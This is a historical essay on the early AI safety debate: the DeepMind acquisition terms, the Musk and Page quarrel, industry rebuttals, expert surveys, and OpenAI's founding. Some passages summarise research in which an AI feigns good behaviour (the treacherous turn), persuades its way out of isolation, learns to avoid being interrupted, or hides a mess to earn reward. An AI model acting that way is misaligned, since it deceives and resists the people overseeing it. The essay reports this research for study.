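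This story is flattering to DeepMind. Metz and colleagues attribute the rival approaches to three unnamed people familiar with the matter, and anyone close to the company would have wanted readers to know that its founders put safety before money. Google was also attractive because its chief executive had wanted AI since before Facebook existed, it had more computers than anyone, and it agreed to let DeepMind operate separately. Hassabis also insisted on staying in London. The founders probably turned down a larger payout, but nobody can say how much of the difference they gave up for safety.

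Musk heard about Google's plans at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype, trying to persuade Hassabis not to sell. According to Isaacson, Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." By then Hassabis had spent much of the year negotiating with Google, and Musk was still looking for funds. Musk's offer would also have left DeepMind under a billionaire's control. His argument would have persuaded Hassabis only if Hassabis trusted him more than Larry Page and could do without Google's computers.

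### The price

Google never published what it paid, and the reported figures vary a good deal:

| Source | Price |
|---|---|
| Fortune (2023) | $500 million |
| Hodson | $600 million |
| Metz and colleagues | $650 million |
| The Economist's *Google's hippocampus* (2016) | $660 million |
| World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) | £400 million |

Some of the figures differ only in currency. A pound bought about $1.65 in January 2014, so £400 million was $660 million, and the last three figures are the same amount. Early press reports also gave $400 million, perhaps because someone mistook pounds for dollars. The lower dollar figures may leave out money that Google would pay only later. Hodson writes that the founders and early employees had to stay for years before they could leave with all their proceeds from the sale. A total of about £400 million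 has the best support.

Hodson calculates that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%. By selling their shares, they also gave up whatever small influence they had over the company. Musk, who had invested to keep an eye on DeepMind, could now do so only if Google let him.

### The safety terms

At the time of the sale, the public knew only a mild version of the terms. *Machine learning*, an article in The Economist, reported that the founders had asked Google for an "ethics board" to consider how it should use machine learning in its products. Such a board could have started immediately on products like advertising or the thermostats Google had just begun to sell, but reviewing products is a very different job from deciding who controls AGI.

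In a 2015 interview, Hassabis said that the ban on military use also covered intelligence work. Later accounts usually describe this part as a ban on surveillance.

The fullest account of the board comes from Hodson, who spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. A person familiar with the transaction told him that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was created, and Google could not take it over on its own. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was much more than a cosmetic concession.

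Someone else close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Nobody has published the agreement. Hodson's report is good evidence that it existed, but the claim about its legal strength comes from one anonymous person who seems to have approved of the agreement.

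It is also unclear whether Hodson's Ethics Board is the body that Page promised Musk. Isaacson calls the promised body a "safety council" and says Musk was to be a member. Metz and colleagues describe a board of outsiders that first met in August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. A panel of DeepMind's founders could protect the company from Google but would not provide independent oversight of DeepMind. The founders may have wanted both kinds of protection and used the word "ethics" to describe both.

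### Fear as a bargaining term

A company that sells itself normally gives the buyer control of everything it owns. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money but also wanted to keep control of AGI, the most valuable thing they might ever make. They argued that AGI might destroy humanity and that no company should control it alone. If they had only wanted independence, Google could have offered them more money to give it up, but this argument was much harder to overcome with a higher price. It was credible because Legg had been making it for years before he had a company to sell.

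They could insist on it because researchers were scarce. Hinton's auction had shown how much companies would pay for three good ones, and DeepMind had dozens. Google also had little to lose in the short run. If AGI was as distant as Norvig had jokingly implied, a promise about who would control it would not constrain Google for many years, and meanwhile Google could use everything else DeepMind produced. In early February, Fortune (2014) speculated that DeepMind might work on thermostats, robots or self-driving cars. Page thought AGI was closer than most people did, so the promise may have meant more to him.

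The fear could still have been sincere. The founders gave up money from Facebook, which is better evidence of conviction than any speech. But their terms also increased their own power. People who believe that AGI is dangerous and that they are unusually careful will conclude that they should be in charge of it, so Hassabis and his colleagues would have asked for much the same contract whether they feared AGI or simply wanted control.

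The ban on military use was the easier of Google's promises to enforce, because it applied immediately and the engineers who would have to build a weapon would know they were building one. They could refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

The promise about AGI was much weaker. To enforce it, somebody would first have to decide that AGI existed. DeepMind's own definition of intelligence was a sum that nobody could calculate, and its researchers would probably reach AGI through small improvements, each of which Google could reasonably call a product. Somebody would also have to take Google to court. After the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace the directors, who decide whether a company sues. A contract between Google and DeepMind would therefore be of limited use if the two fell out, unless it also let the founders or the panel's members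 enforce it themselves. English law allows this, and good barristers would have thought of it, but the text is unpublished, so it isn't publicly known whether the contract included such a right. Even then, a judge would have to rule quickly enough to matter, and in a hard takeoff there might not be time even to file a claim.

In practice the founders relied more on their staff. Hodson reports that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google preferred keeping them in London to losing them to Facebook or Apple. This let Hassabis protect DeepMind's independence without relying on legal terms, but the protection would fade as employees collected their money or other companies caught up, and Google could wait. The founders soon came to think that they needed stronger protection.

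### Page, Musk and the "speciesist" quarrel

Musk didn't want "Larry" to control AI because the two men had been arguing about it for years. They had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. Isaacson writes that on these visits Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively, and Page dismissed them. Their best-known quarrel took place at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley.

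Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the argument beside a fire pit after dinner. Page, who has damaged vocal cords, spoke in a whisper, and some of the other guests came closer to listen. He said people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital beings of the future. In Isaacson's version, Page also asks why a conscious machine would be worth less than a conscious person, and Musk swears and says he is pro-human.

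Page's position is less strange than it sounds. Since the 1970s, philosophers who write about animals have used "speciesism" to mean discounting a creature's interests because it belongs to another species. If that is a prejudice, and machines can be conscious, then discounting a mind because it runs on silicon seems equally unfair. Page also seems to have expected people to merge with the machines, which is much milder than hoping for human extinction.

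His argument is weakest where he says the best would win, because a competition for resources favours whoever is best at getting resources. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, the winner could be a brilliant planner with worthless goals, and it might not be conscious.

Musk thought that human consciousness was rare in the universe and that people had a duty to preserve it. He could have made a stronger case that didn't depend on favoring his own species. Even someone who gives conscious machines full moral weight can object to a process that might kill everyone alive, without their consent, and replace them with successors that may feel nothing. Musk instead appealed to loyalty to humanity, which was what Page was accusing him of.

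Page seems never to have given his own account in public, and his side comes almost entirely from other people. The most sympathetic version is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that holding it back would be wrong. Tegmark makes Page sound principled, even though Musk had funded Tegmark's institute.

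Isaacson dates the party to 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, during Musk's 44th birthday celebration. The later date is more likely. Two guests supported Metz and colleagues' account, and Musk placed the exchange in 2015 when he testified in April 2026, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Isaacson's chronology for these years is also unreliable. He writes that Musk approached President Obama after deciding that Google's safety council was useless, but he dates Musk's meeting with Obama to May 2015, and the council did not meet until August. Since Page and Musk argued so often, Isaacson may have combined two occasions.

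The date matters because Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. If the insult came in July 2015, it cannot have started OpenAI, since Altman had proposed an AI lab to Musk in May. It also cannot have started Musk's distrust of Page, which was already evident in 2013. If Isaacson's date is right, the insult came first, but Musk then waited two years to act on it and in the meantime accepted a seat on a safety council with Page. Musk has elsewhere called the insult "the last straw", which is much more believable. It may well have made him more willing to fund the lab Altman suggested.

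Musk also gave the court a simpler reason for founding OpenAI. He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). That would have been a reason to found a rival even if Page had never insulted him. The story of the insult suited his lawsuit better because it presented OpenAI as founded to defend humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk's real concern was beating Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt also suggested Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control.

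The friendship may have ended for another reason. In 2023, Fortune reported that it ended because Musk had recruited Sutskever, one of the three researchers Google had paid $44 million for, to work at OpenAI.

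## 2014–2017: The warnings become public and rival firms answer them

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, hardly anyone outside a small circle of theorists, founders and investors had heard the argument that AI might destroy humanity. A year later, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all made the argument in public. Reporters then asked executives and chief scientists at the companies spending the most on AI about it, and most of them rejected it.

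### The public warnings

On 1 May 2014 Hawking published an article in the Independent with Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article was timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a dying scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

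Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It combined the arguments from his papers with a long discussion of how to control a superintelligent machine. A project can limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, or try to shape its goals. Bostrom found problems with both. An isolated machine is useless unless it communicates with someone, and it might persuade that person to let it out. Good behaviour doesn't show that a machine has the right goals, because it might be pretending. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already raised this possibility, which Bostrom named the treacherous turn.

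Musk recommended the book on Twitter in early August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably our biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, comparing it to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is always sure he can control the demon.

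In November a comment by Musk appeared on Edge, a website for scientists and writers, and soon disappeared. He warned of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most, and said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving. No other warning that winter was precise enough to check, and the ten years passed without a disaster of the kind he feared.

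Hawking told the BBC on 2 December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". On 28 January 2015, Gates said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that superintelligence would become a concern a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

These famous men brought the warnings a larger audience, but their agreement added little evidence that the warnings were right. Musk and Gates both recommended Bostrom's book, and Hawking had written his article with two people who belonged to the same network. Only Russell did AI research for a living.

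Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog on 25 February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A week later he asked governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but he did not explain how a regulator would tell them apart. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

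By June 2015 Altman and Musk were discussing an open letter on regulation. In an email that Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman suggested holding the letter until their planned AI lab was under way, then releasing it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. Waiting would have let Altman speak with more authority, as the founder of a lab. It also meant that he would start building AI before releasing a letter that called for regulating it. OpenAI launched that December, and the letter seems never to have appeared.

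### The Puerto Rico conference

People who feared AI and people who doubted the danger met in private before most of them argued in public. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan that was closed to journalists. Tallinn helped pay for it. Big companies already had close ties to the subject. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, five of whom worked for Google or Microsoft: DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research lab.

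Demis Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in another, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel. Ilya Sutskever, who still worked at Google, was in the group photograph. Before the end of the year, he and Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival to Google.

The conference produced an open letter. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), in the version printed in AI Magazine, called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and listed economics, law and computer security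 among the relevant fields.

Almost anyone could agree with the letter, which did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, signed it although he thought the talk of catastrophe was overblown. The signatures show that many leading researchers wanted more work on safety, but they are poor evidence that those researchers shared Musk's fears.

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he said he wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced a global research programme. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, and the largest grant went to a policy centre under Bostrom. Musk's gift was less than a quarter of what Google had paid to hire Geoffrey Hinton and his two students.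 But few academics had been able to get money for this work before, and the gift made it easier for them to take the subject seriously and stay employed.

### The companies respond

Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, had taught machine learning at Stanford and helped create Google Brain (Harris, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, 2015). The day after Gates's remarks on Reddit, Ng told a conference in San Francisco that the worst likely outcome was mass unemployment (InformationWeek, *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work*, 2015). When a reporter brought up Musk and Hawking, Ng said that, as someone who shipped AI products, "I don't see any realistic path" from that work to the catastrophe they described (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*).

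Andrew Ng's best-known reply compared fear of AI catastrophe to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He first used the comparison in 2015 and kept changing its target. In a written answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied it to "AI evil superintelligence" and added that people had not even landed on Mars. On 9 March 2016 he applied it to "killer robots", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. A year later he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. Bostrom's argument does not require AI to be evil or sentient, so Ng was often answering a weaker claim than the one in Bostrom's book.

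Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg first tried to change Musk's mind in private. The journalist Cade Metz later reported that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in November 2014 with LeCun and other Facebook staff, who failed to persuade him.

By April 2016 Musk and Zuckerberg were arguing through the press. In an email released in Musk v. Altman, a colleague of the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked Musk's chief of staff for a reaction to things Zuckerberg had said since Dowd interviewed Musk. According to the email, Zuckerberg, on a visit to Germany, had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". He had also said that some people "fearmonger" about AI when disease and violence were much likelier to cause disasters, and had urged a conference of developers to "choose hope over fear". A journalist who wants a reply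 has reason to pick the sharpest phrases, so the email is better evidence of what Musk heard than of Zuckerberg's tone.

Musk replied on 27 April that history shows powerful technology to be a double-edged sword. He gave the example of Microsoft's new chatbot, which users had taught within a day to post racist abuse. AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", he wrote, and "That is why we created OpenAI." Zuckerberg had dismissed the idea of machines out of control, but Musk's reply was mostly about who would own them. Musk knew his answer would be published, and it promoted the lab he had launched four months earlier.

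The quarrel became famous in July 2017. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk civilisation faced and that regulators had to act before a disaster, because afterwards would be too late. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mark Zuckerberg shuts down AI naysayers*, he said that he kept "sounding the alarm bell" but that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Eight days later, someone asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears while he was taking questions on video (Clifford, South China Morning Post). Zuckerberg replied that he was "really optimistic" (World Economic Forum, 2017) and that he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called such talk "pretty irresponsible".

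In July 2017, Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed publicly about AI without answering each other's arguments. Musk tweeted on 25 July that he had discussed AI with Zuckerberg and that "His understanding of the subject is limited." Fortune (2017) reported that Zuckerberg then posted about an award a Facebook AI paper had just won.

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a conference in Stockholm in June 2016 that neither Hawking nor Musk, whom he called a physicist, was a computer scientist. He described people racing to switch off computers while an AI copied itself from one machine to the next, and dismissed the scene as "a movie". DeepMind's founders, who also worked for Alphabet, had sat on the Puerto Rico committee and signed the letter.

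On 28 January 2015, Microsoft founder Bill Gates and the company's research chief, Eric Horvitz, disagreed about the danger of people losing control of intelligent machines. The BBC reported Horvitz's view the same day Gates was writing on Reddit: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Horvitz still thought the problem was worth studying, and he expected people to solve it. He had led the field's 2009 panel on the question and had just helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting.

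Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In December 2014 he wrote that the dystopian view of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy".

All these speakers had something at stake. A reputation for endangering humanity would have made it harder for Baidu and Facebook to attract researchers and customers and to avoid new rules. Alphabet had the same interests, and Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had spent years defending the company to governments. Etzioni had no product to protect, but his institute existed to advance AI, and Microsoft's other founder, Paul Allen, funded it. On the other side, Musk had a new lab to staff, and Altman was about to propose it.

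These interests explain less about people's positions than they seem to, so the arguments have to be judged separately from them. Opinion was divided inside both Google and Microsoft. Ng had as much reason as anyone to reassure the public, yet he kept telling people that his own technology would put them out of work.

### Four arguments against worrying

The most common argument was that AGI was too far away to worry about. LeCun said in October 2017 that machines were "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence. Ng's argument was more careful than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, which he granted might happen one day, but said it was not productive to work on the problem now. The field's early history partly supports him, because Yudkowsky's circle had hoped to inspect an AI's code, and that approach did not suit the neural networks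 that came later.

Overpopulation on Mars was still a poor comparison. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on. Crowding happens slowly and visibly, and nobody in 2015 was spending billions to bring it about. Russell later suggested a better analogy: moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also often noted that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. This shows only that experts can be badly wrong about timing, and they can also expect progress too soon, as AI researchers did in the 1950s. But if the date is uncertain and preparation might take decades, a best guess that AGI is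 far off is not enough to justify waiting.

According to a second-hand summary in the same discussion, LeCun agreed with Musk that important problems would arise as human-level AI approached, and thought people should talk about them but not act yet.

Others argued that machines would have no drive to dominate. People compete for power because evolution shaped them to, they said, while an AI would have only the goals its builders gave it. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that such fears project an alpha-male psychology onto the idea of intelligence. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American in 2019. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is related, since a system that only answers questions has no plans that anything could obstruct.

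The argument that AI lacks ambition is a good answer to films, but Steve Omohundro had already answered it in 2008 with his example of a chess-playing robot that won't let anyone switch it off. Russell restated the danger in 2014 without mentioning drives. Suppose a system pursues a goal that depends on only some of the things it can affect. It will often push the others to an extreme if that helps even slightly, and some of them may matter to people. An AI told only to maximise a factory's output, for example, has no reason to leave any water in the river. The danger comes from the instruction, so a lack of ambition doesn't prevent it. Etzioni's point is stronger, because Russell's argument applies only to a system that acts on the world to reach a goal, but DeepMind had set out to build such systems.

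A more practical argument was that engineers fix faults as they find them. Cars and aeroplanes became safer this way, and Schmidt's off switch is the simplest fix. The argument is right about most faults, including nearly all those in the AI systems of 2016. It fails if the first serious fault kills everyone, or if the machine hides the fault until nobody can correct it.

In June 2016, the month of Schmidt's speech, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which addressed the problem Schmidt had found comical. They considered a robot that earns reward by working and that people sometimes stop. Since it earns less when stopped, it may learn to avoid the people who stop it. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the rule behind DeepMind's Atari program, updates its estimates using the value of the best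 next action, max Q(s′, a′), whatever the machine actually does. Interruptions change what the machine does but not that maximum, so in the long run the machine does not learn to resist them. Sarsa, another standard rule, learns from the action actually taken and needs a small change to get the same result.

The paper supported both sides. Engineers could work on the problem in advance, as Horvitz expected, but the off switch was not automatically safe. The proof covered simple machines that learn from many interruptions, not a machine that understands the switch beforehand and plans around it.

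The last complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and invites bad laws. Ng said at Stanford that hype about evil AI whitewashed the more serious problem of job losses. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times in June 2016 that biased software was already harming people in policing and hiring, and that rich white men feared a future machine overlord because existing AI didn't threaten them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that he feared unemployment and terrorists with AI more than "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

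Attention is limited, and many newspapers illustrated AI stories with the Terminator. But the complaint depends on the assumption that people who worried about extinction would otherwise have worked on bias or jobs, and it is not evidence about whether the danger is real. The two concerns also overlapped in practice. The Puerto Rico conference had one session on AI's effect on the economy and another on law. In June 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems such as stopping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or from hiding the mess to earn its reward. Solving them would help with ordinary products as well as with AGI.

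The complaint about regulation was stronger in 2017, because nobody knew what a law against superintelligence should forbid. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told Musk he was surprised to hear a businessman ask for rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the government should first learn what was going on. That September, Etzioni proposed in the New York Times that governments regulate uses of AI instead. He wrote that whoever operates an AI system should answer for it under existing law, and that the system should disclose that it isn't human and keep people's data private.

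His rules would have dealt sensibly with most harms, but they relied on holding operators liable, which works only if people survive to sue. Critics later accused AI companies of spreading fear to win rules that would shut out competitors. In 2017, though, the largest companies mostly played down the danger, and the loudest call for regulation came from the backer of a small nonprofit.

### What AI researchers thought

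Both sides claimed to have the experts behind them. Bostrom's supporters quoted figures from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years after that. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect would be bad, including an 18% chance of existential catastrophe.

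Those 170 respondents were not typical AI researchers. The two men had invited 549 people in four groups, and 115 of the respondents had attended conferences the men had organised or hosted, including one for AGI enthusiasts. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors were less alarmed, giving a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and an 8% chance of catastrophe.

People who thought the question silly were also less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter. Both men said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to make a reliable forecast.

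Etzioni tried to correct this picture in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat. He had asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, and 80 answered. None said within ten years, 7.5% said ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% said more than twenty-five and 25% said never. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in reply that he had not asked whether it was dangerous. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, also regretted that Etzioni's question was too different to compare with the earlier survey. Bostrom's most-cited respondents had also expected superintelligence to take more than twenty-five years.

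In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a better survey. In May and June 2016 they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's two leading machine learning conferences, without revealing the subject in the invitation, and 352 replied. Dafoe was on the team and the Future of Life Institute helped fund it, so they were not neutral either, but most of their sample had no connection with Bostrom's circle.

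"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a 2017 paper, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Some respondents were asked instead about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, and their answer was 122 years. People who had thought hard about the date would not have been so sensitive to wording. Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected the machines 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. These forecasts are therefore better treated as a sign of the respondents' mood than as estimates of when such machines will arrive.

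The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction and a 10% chance of machines becoming vastly better than people within two years of matching them. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument. Seventy per cent agreed that it described at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give safety research in general more priority, and only 12% wanted it to give less. The typical researcher therefore agreed with Musk that the danger was real, but also with Ng that it could wait.

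Later evidence supports Musk's view that AI would advance quickly, though not his ten-year deadline. Respondents in 2016 expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay in about ten years and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about thirty-four. ChatGPT could write the essay by the end of 2022, and in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Horowitz (2022) reports in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers in late 2019 still gave 2060 as the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI. When members of the original team repeated their survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, that date had moved earlier, to 2047. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

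Some of the sceptics later changed their minds, though Ng and LeCun did not. Schmidt warned in May 2023 that AI could harm or kill a great many people. Horvitz and Hinton signed that month's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton, who had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, also left Google so that he could speak freely.

### Agreements about the race

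The companies disagreed about the risk of extinction, but on 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would study the technology's effects and recommend good practice. Its first co-chairs were Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, who had both helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017. The founders said the Partnership would not lobby governments, and they gave it no power to inspect or stop a member's work. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) observed that most members were Western, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up.

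In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. Musk and Hassabis, by then backing rival labs, sat on the same panel about superintelligence. The organisers had collected proposals beforehand and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Hassabis, Altman, Sutskever and LeCun all signed the final list, and GeekWire reported that Musk publicised it in a series of tweets.

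The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain 23 items, most of them hard to oppose. The last closely follows a rule from Bostrom's book, that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and serve widely shared ideals. The fifth is about racing: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." No such standards existed for AGI in 2017, so nobody could show that a lab had violated this principle. Labs could also keep racing under it, as long as they were careful.

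Musk had also told the state governors in July 2017 that companies had little choice about racing: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who discussed the principle with Conn, thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety was to gain more than other people would. That overlooks the most common motive among the founders in this history, which was to keep a rival from misusing AGI. Someone with that motive can cut corners and believe he is doing it for everybody.

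Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had described this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures how much it minds losing.

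Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, where s is now the leader's level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore cut corners whenever

s > Δ / e

and the leader, knowing this, can't safely choose a higher s. If the lead is 0.2 and the teams regard each other's victory as no better than disaster (e = 1), the winner's safety is 0.2 and disaster follows four times out of five. If they mind losing less than half as much (e = 0.4), the chance of disaster falls to one in two.

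The model's numbers are invented, and real laboratories can't measure their lead so precisely. But the model shows why a promise to cooperate on safety was worth little between people who thought as badly of each other as Musk did of Page. It also shows that someone who feared a race could make it worse by persuading people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, or by funding a competitor that could narrow the leader's advantage.

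## 2015–2016: OpenAI is founded to keep Google from building AGI first

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator and thought he could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

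Altman had already written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so he did not invent the fear to please Musk. But the blog had mostly described the danger of the machine itself. In his email to Musk, who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, Altman chose to emphasise the danger of Google owning it.

### A plan for five people

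A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which Hayden Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a guide to the trial exhibits for The Verge. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building and try to create the first general AI, to be used for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where the right use was not obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

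The plan promised to spread the power of AI among everyone, but it left the hard decisions to five rich, unelected men. Altman thought that even the person running the lab should probably not be one of them. Five people can outvote one who goes wrong, an advantage over a single owner, but the arrangement was still much closer to DeepMind's singleton plan than the phrase "individual empowerment" suggests.

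Altman's ideas about pay were more original. The researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, whose value would not depend on what the lab built, so no researcher would get richer by releasing a system before it was safe.

### The meeting at SpaceX

While Musk was discussing a new lab with Altman, he was also on the outside safety board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. The board met at SpaceX in August 2015. Metz and his colleagues at the New York Times report that the meeting included Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt from Google, DeepMind's founders, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. Mustafa Suleyman warned that AI would destroy jobs, that the public would blame Google, and that the company would have to share its wealth. Schmidt thought these worries were overblown, and Page said AI would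 create more jobs than it destroyed.

The participants disagree about why nothing came of the board. In Isaacson's biography, Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, says Musk decided that the board was worthless because Google's executives had no intention of limiting their own power. Hassabis's account comes mainly from Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis believes that Musk and Hoffman used what they heard at SpaceX to help start a competitor. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the book is good evidence of what Hassabis believes but weaker evidence that he is right. Hoffman's version is harder to find.

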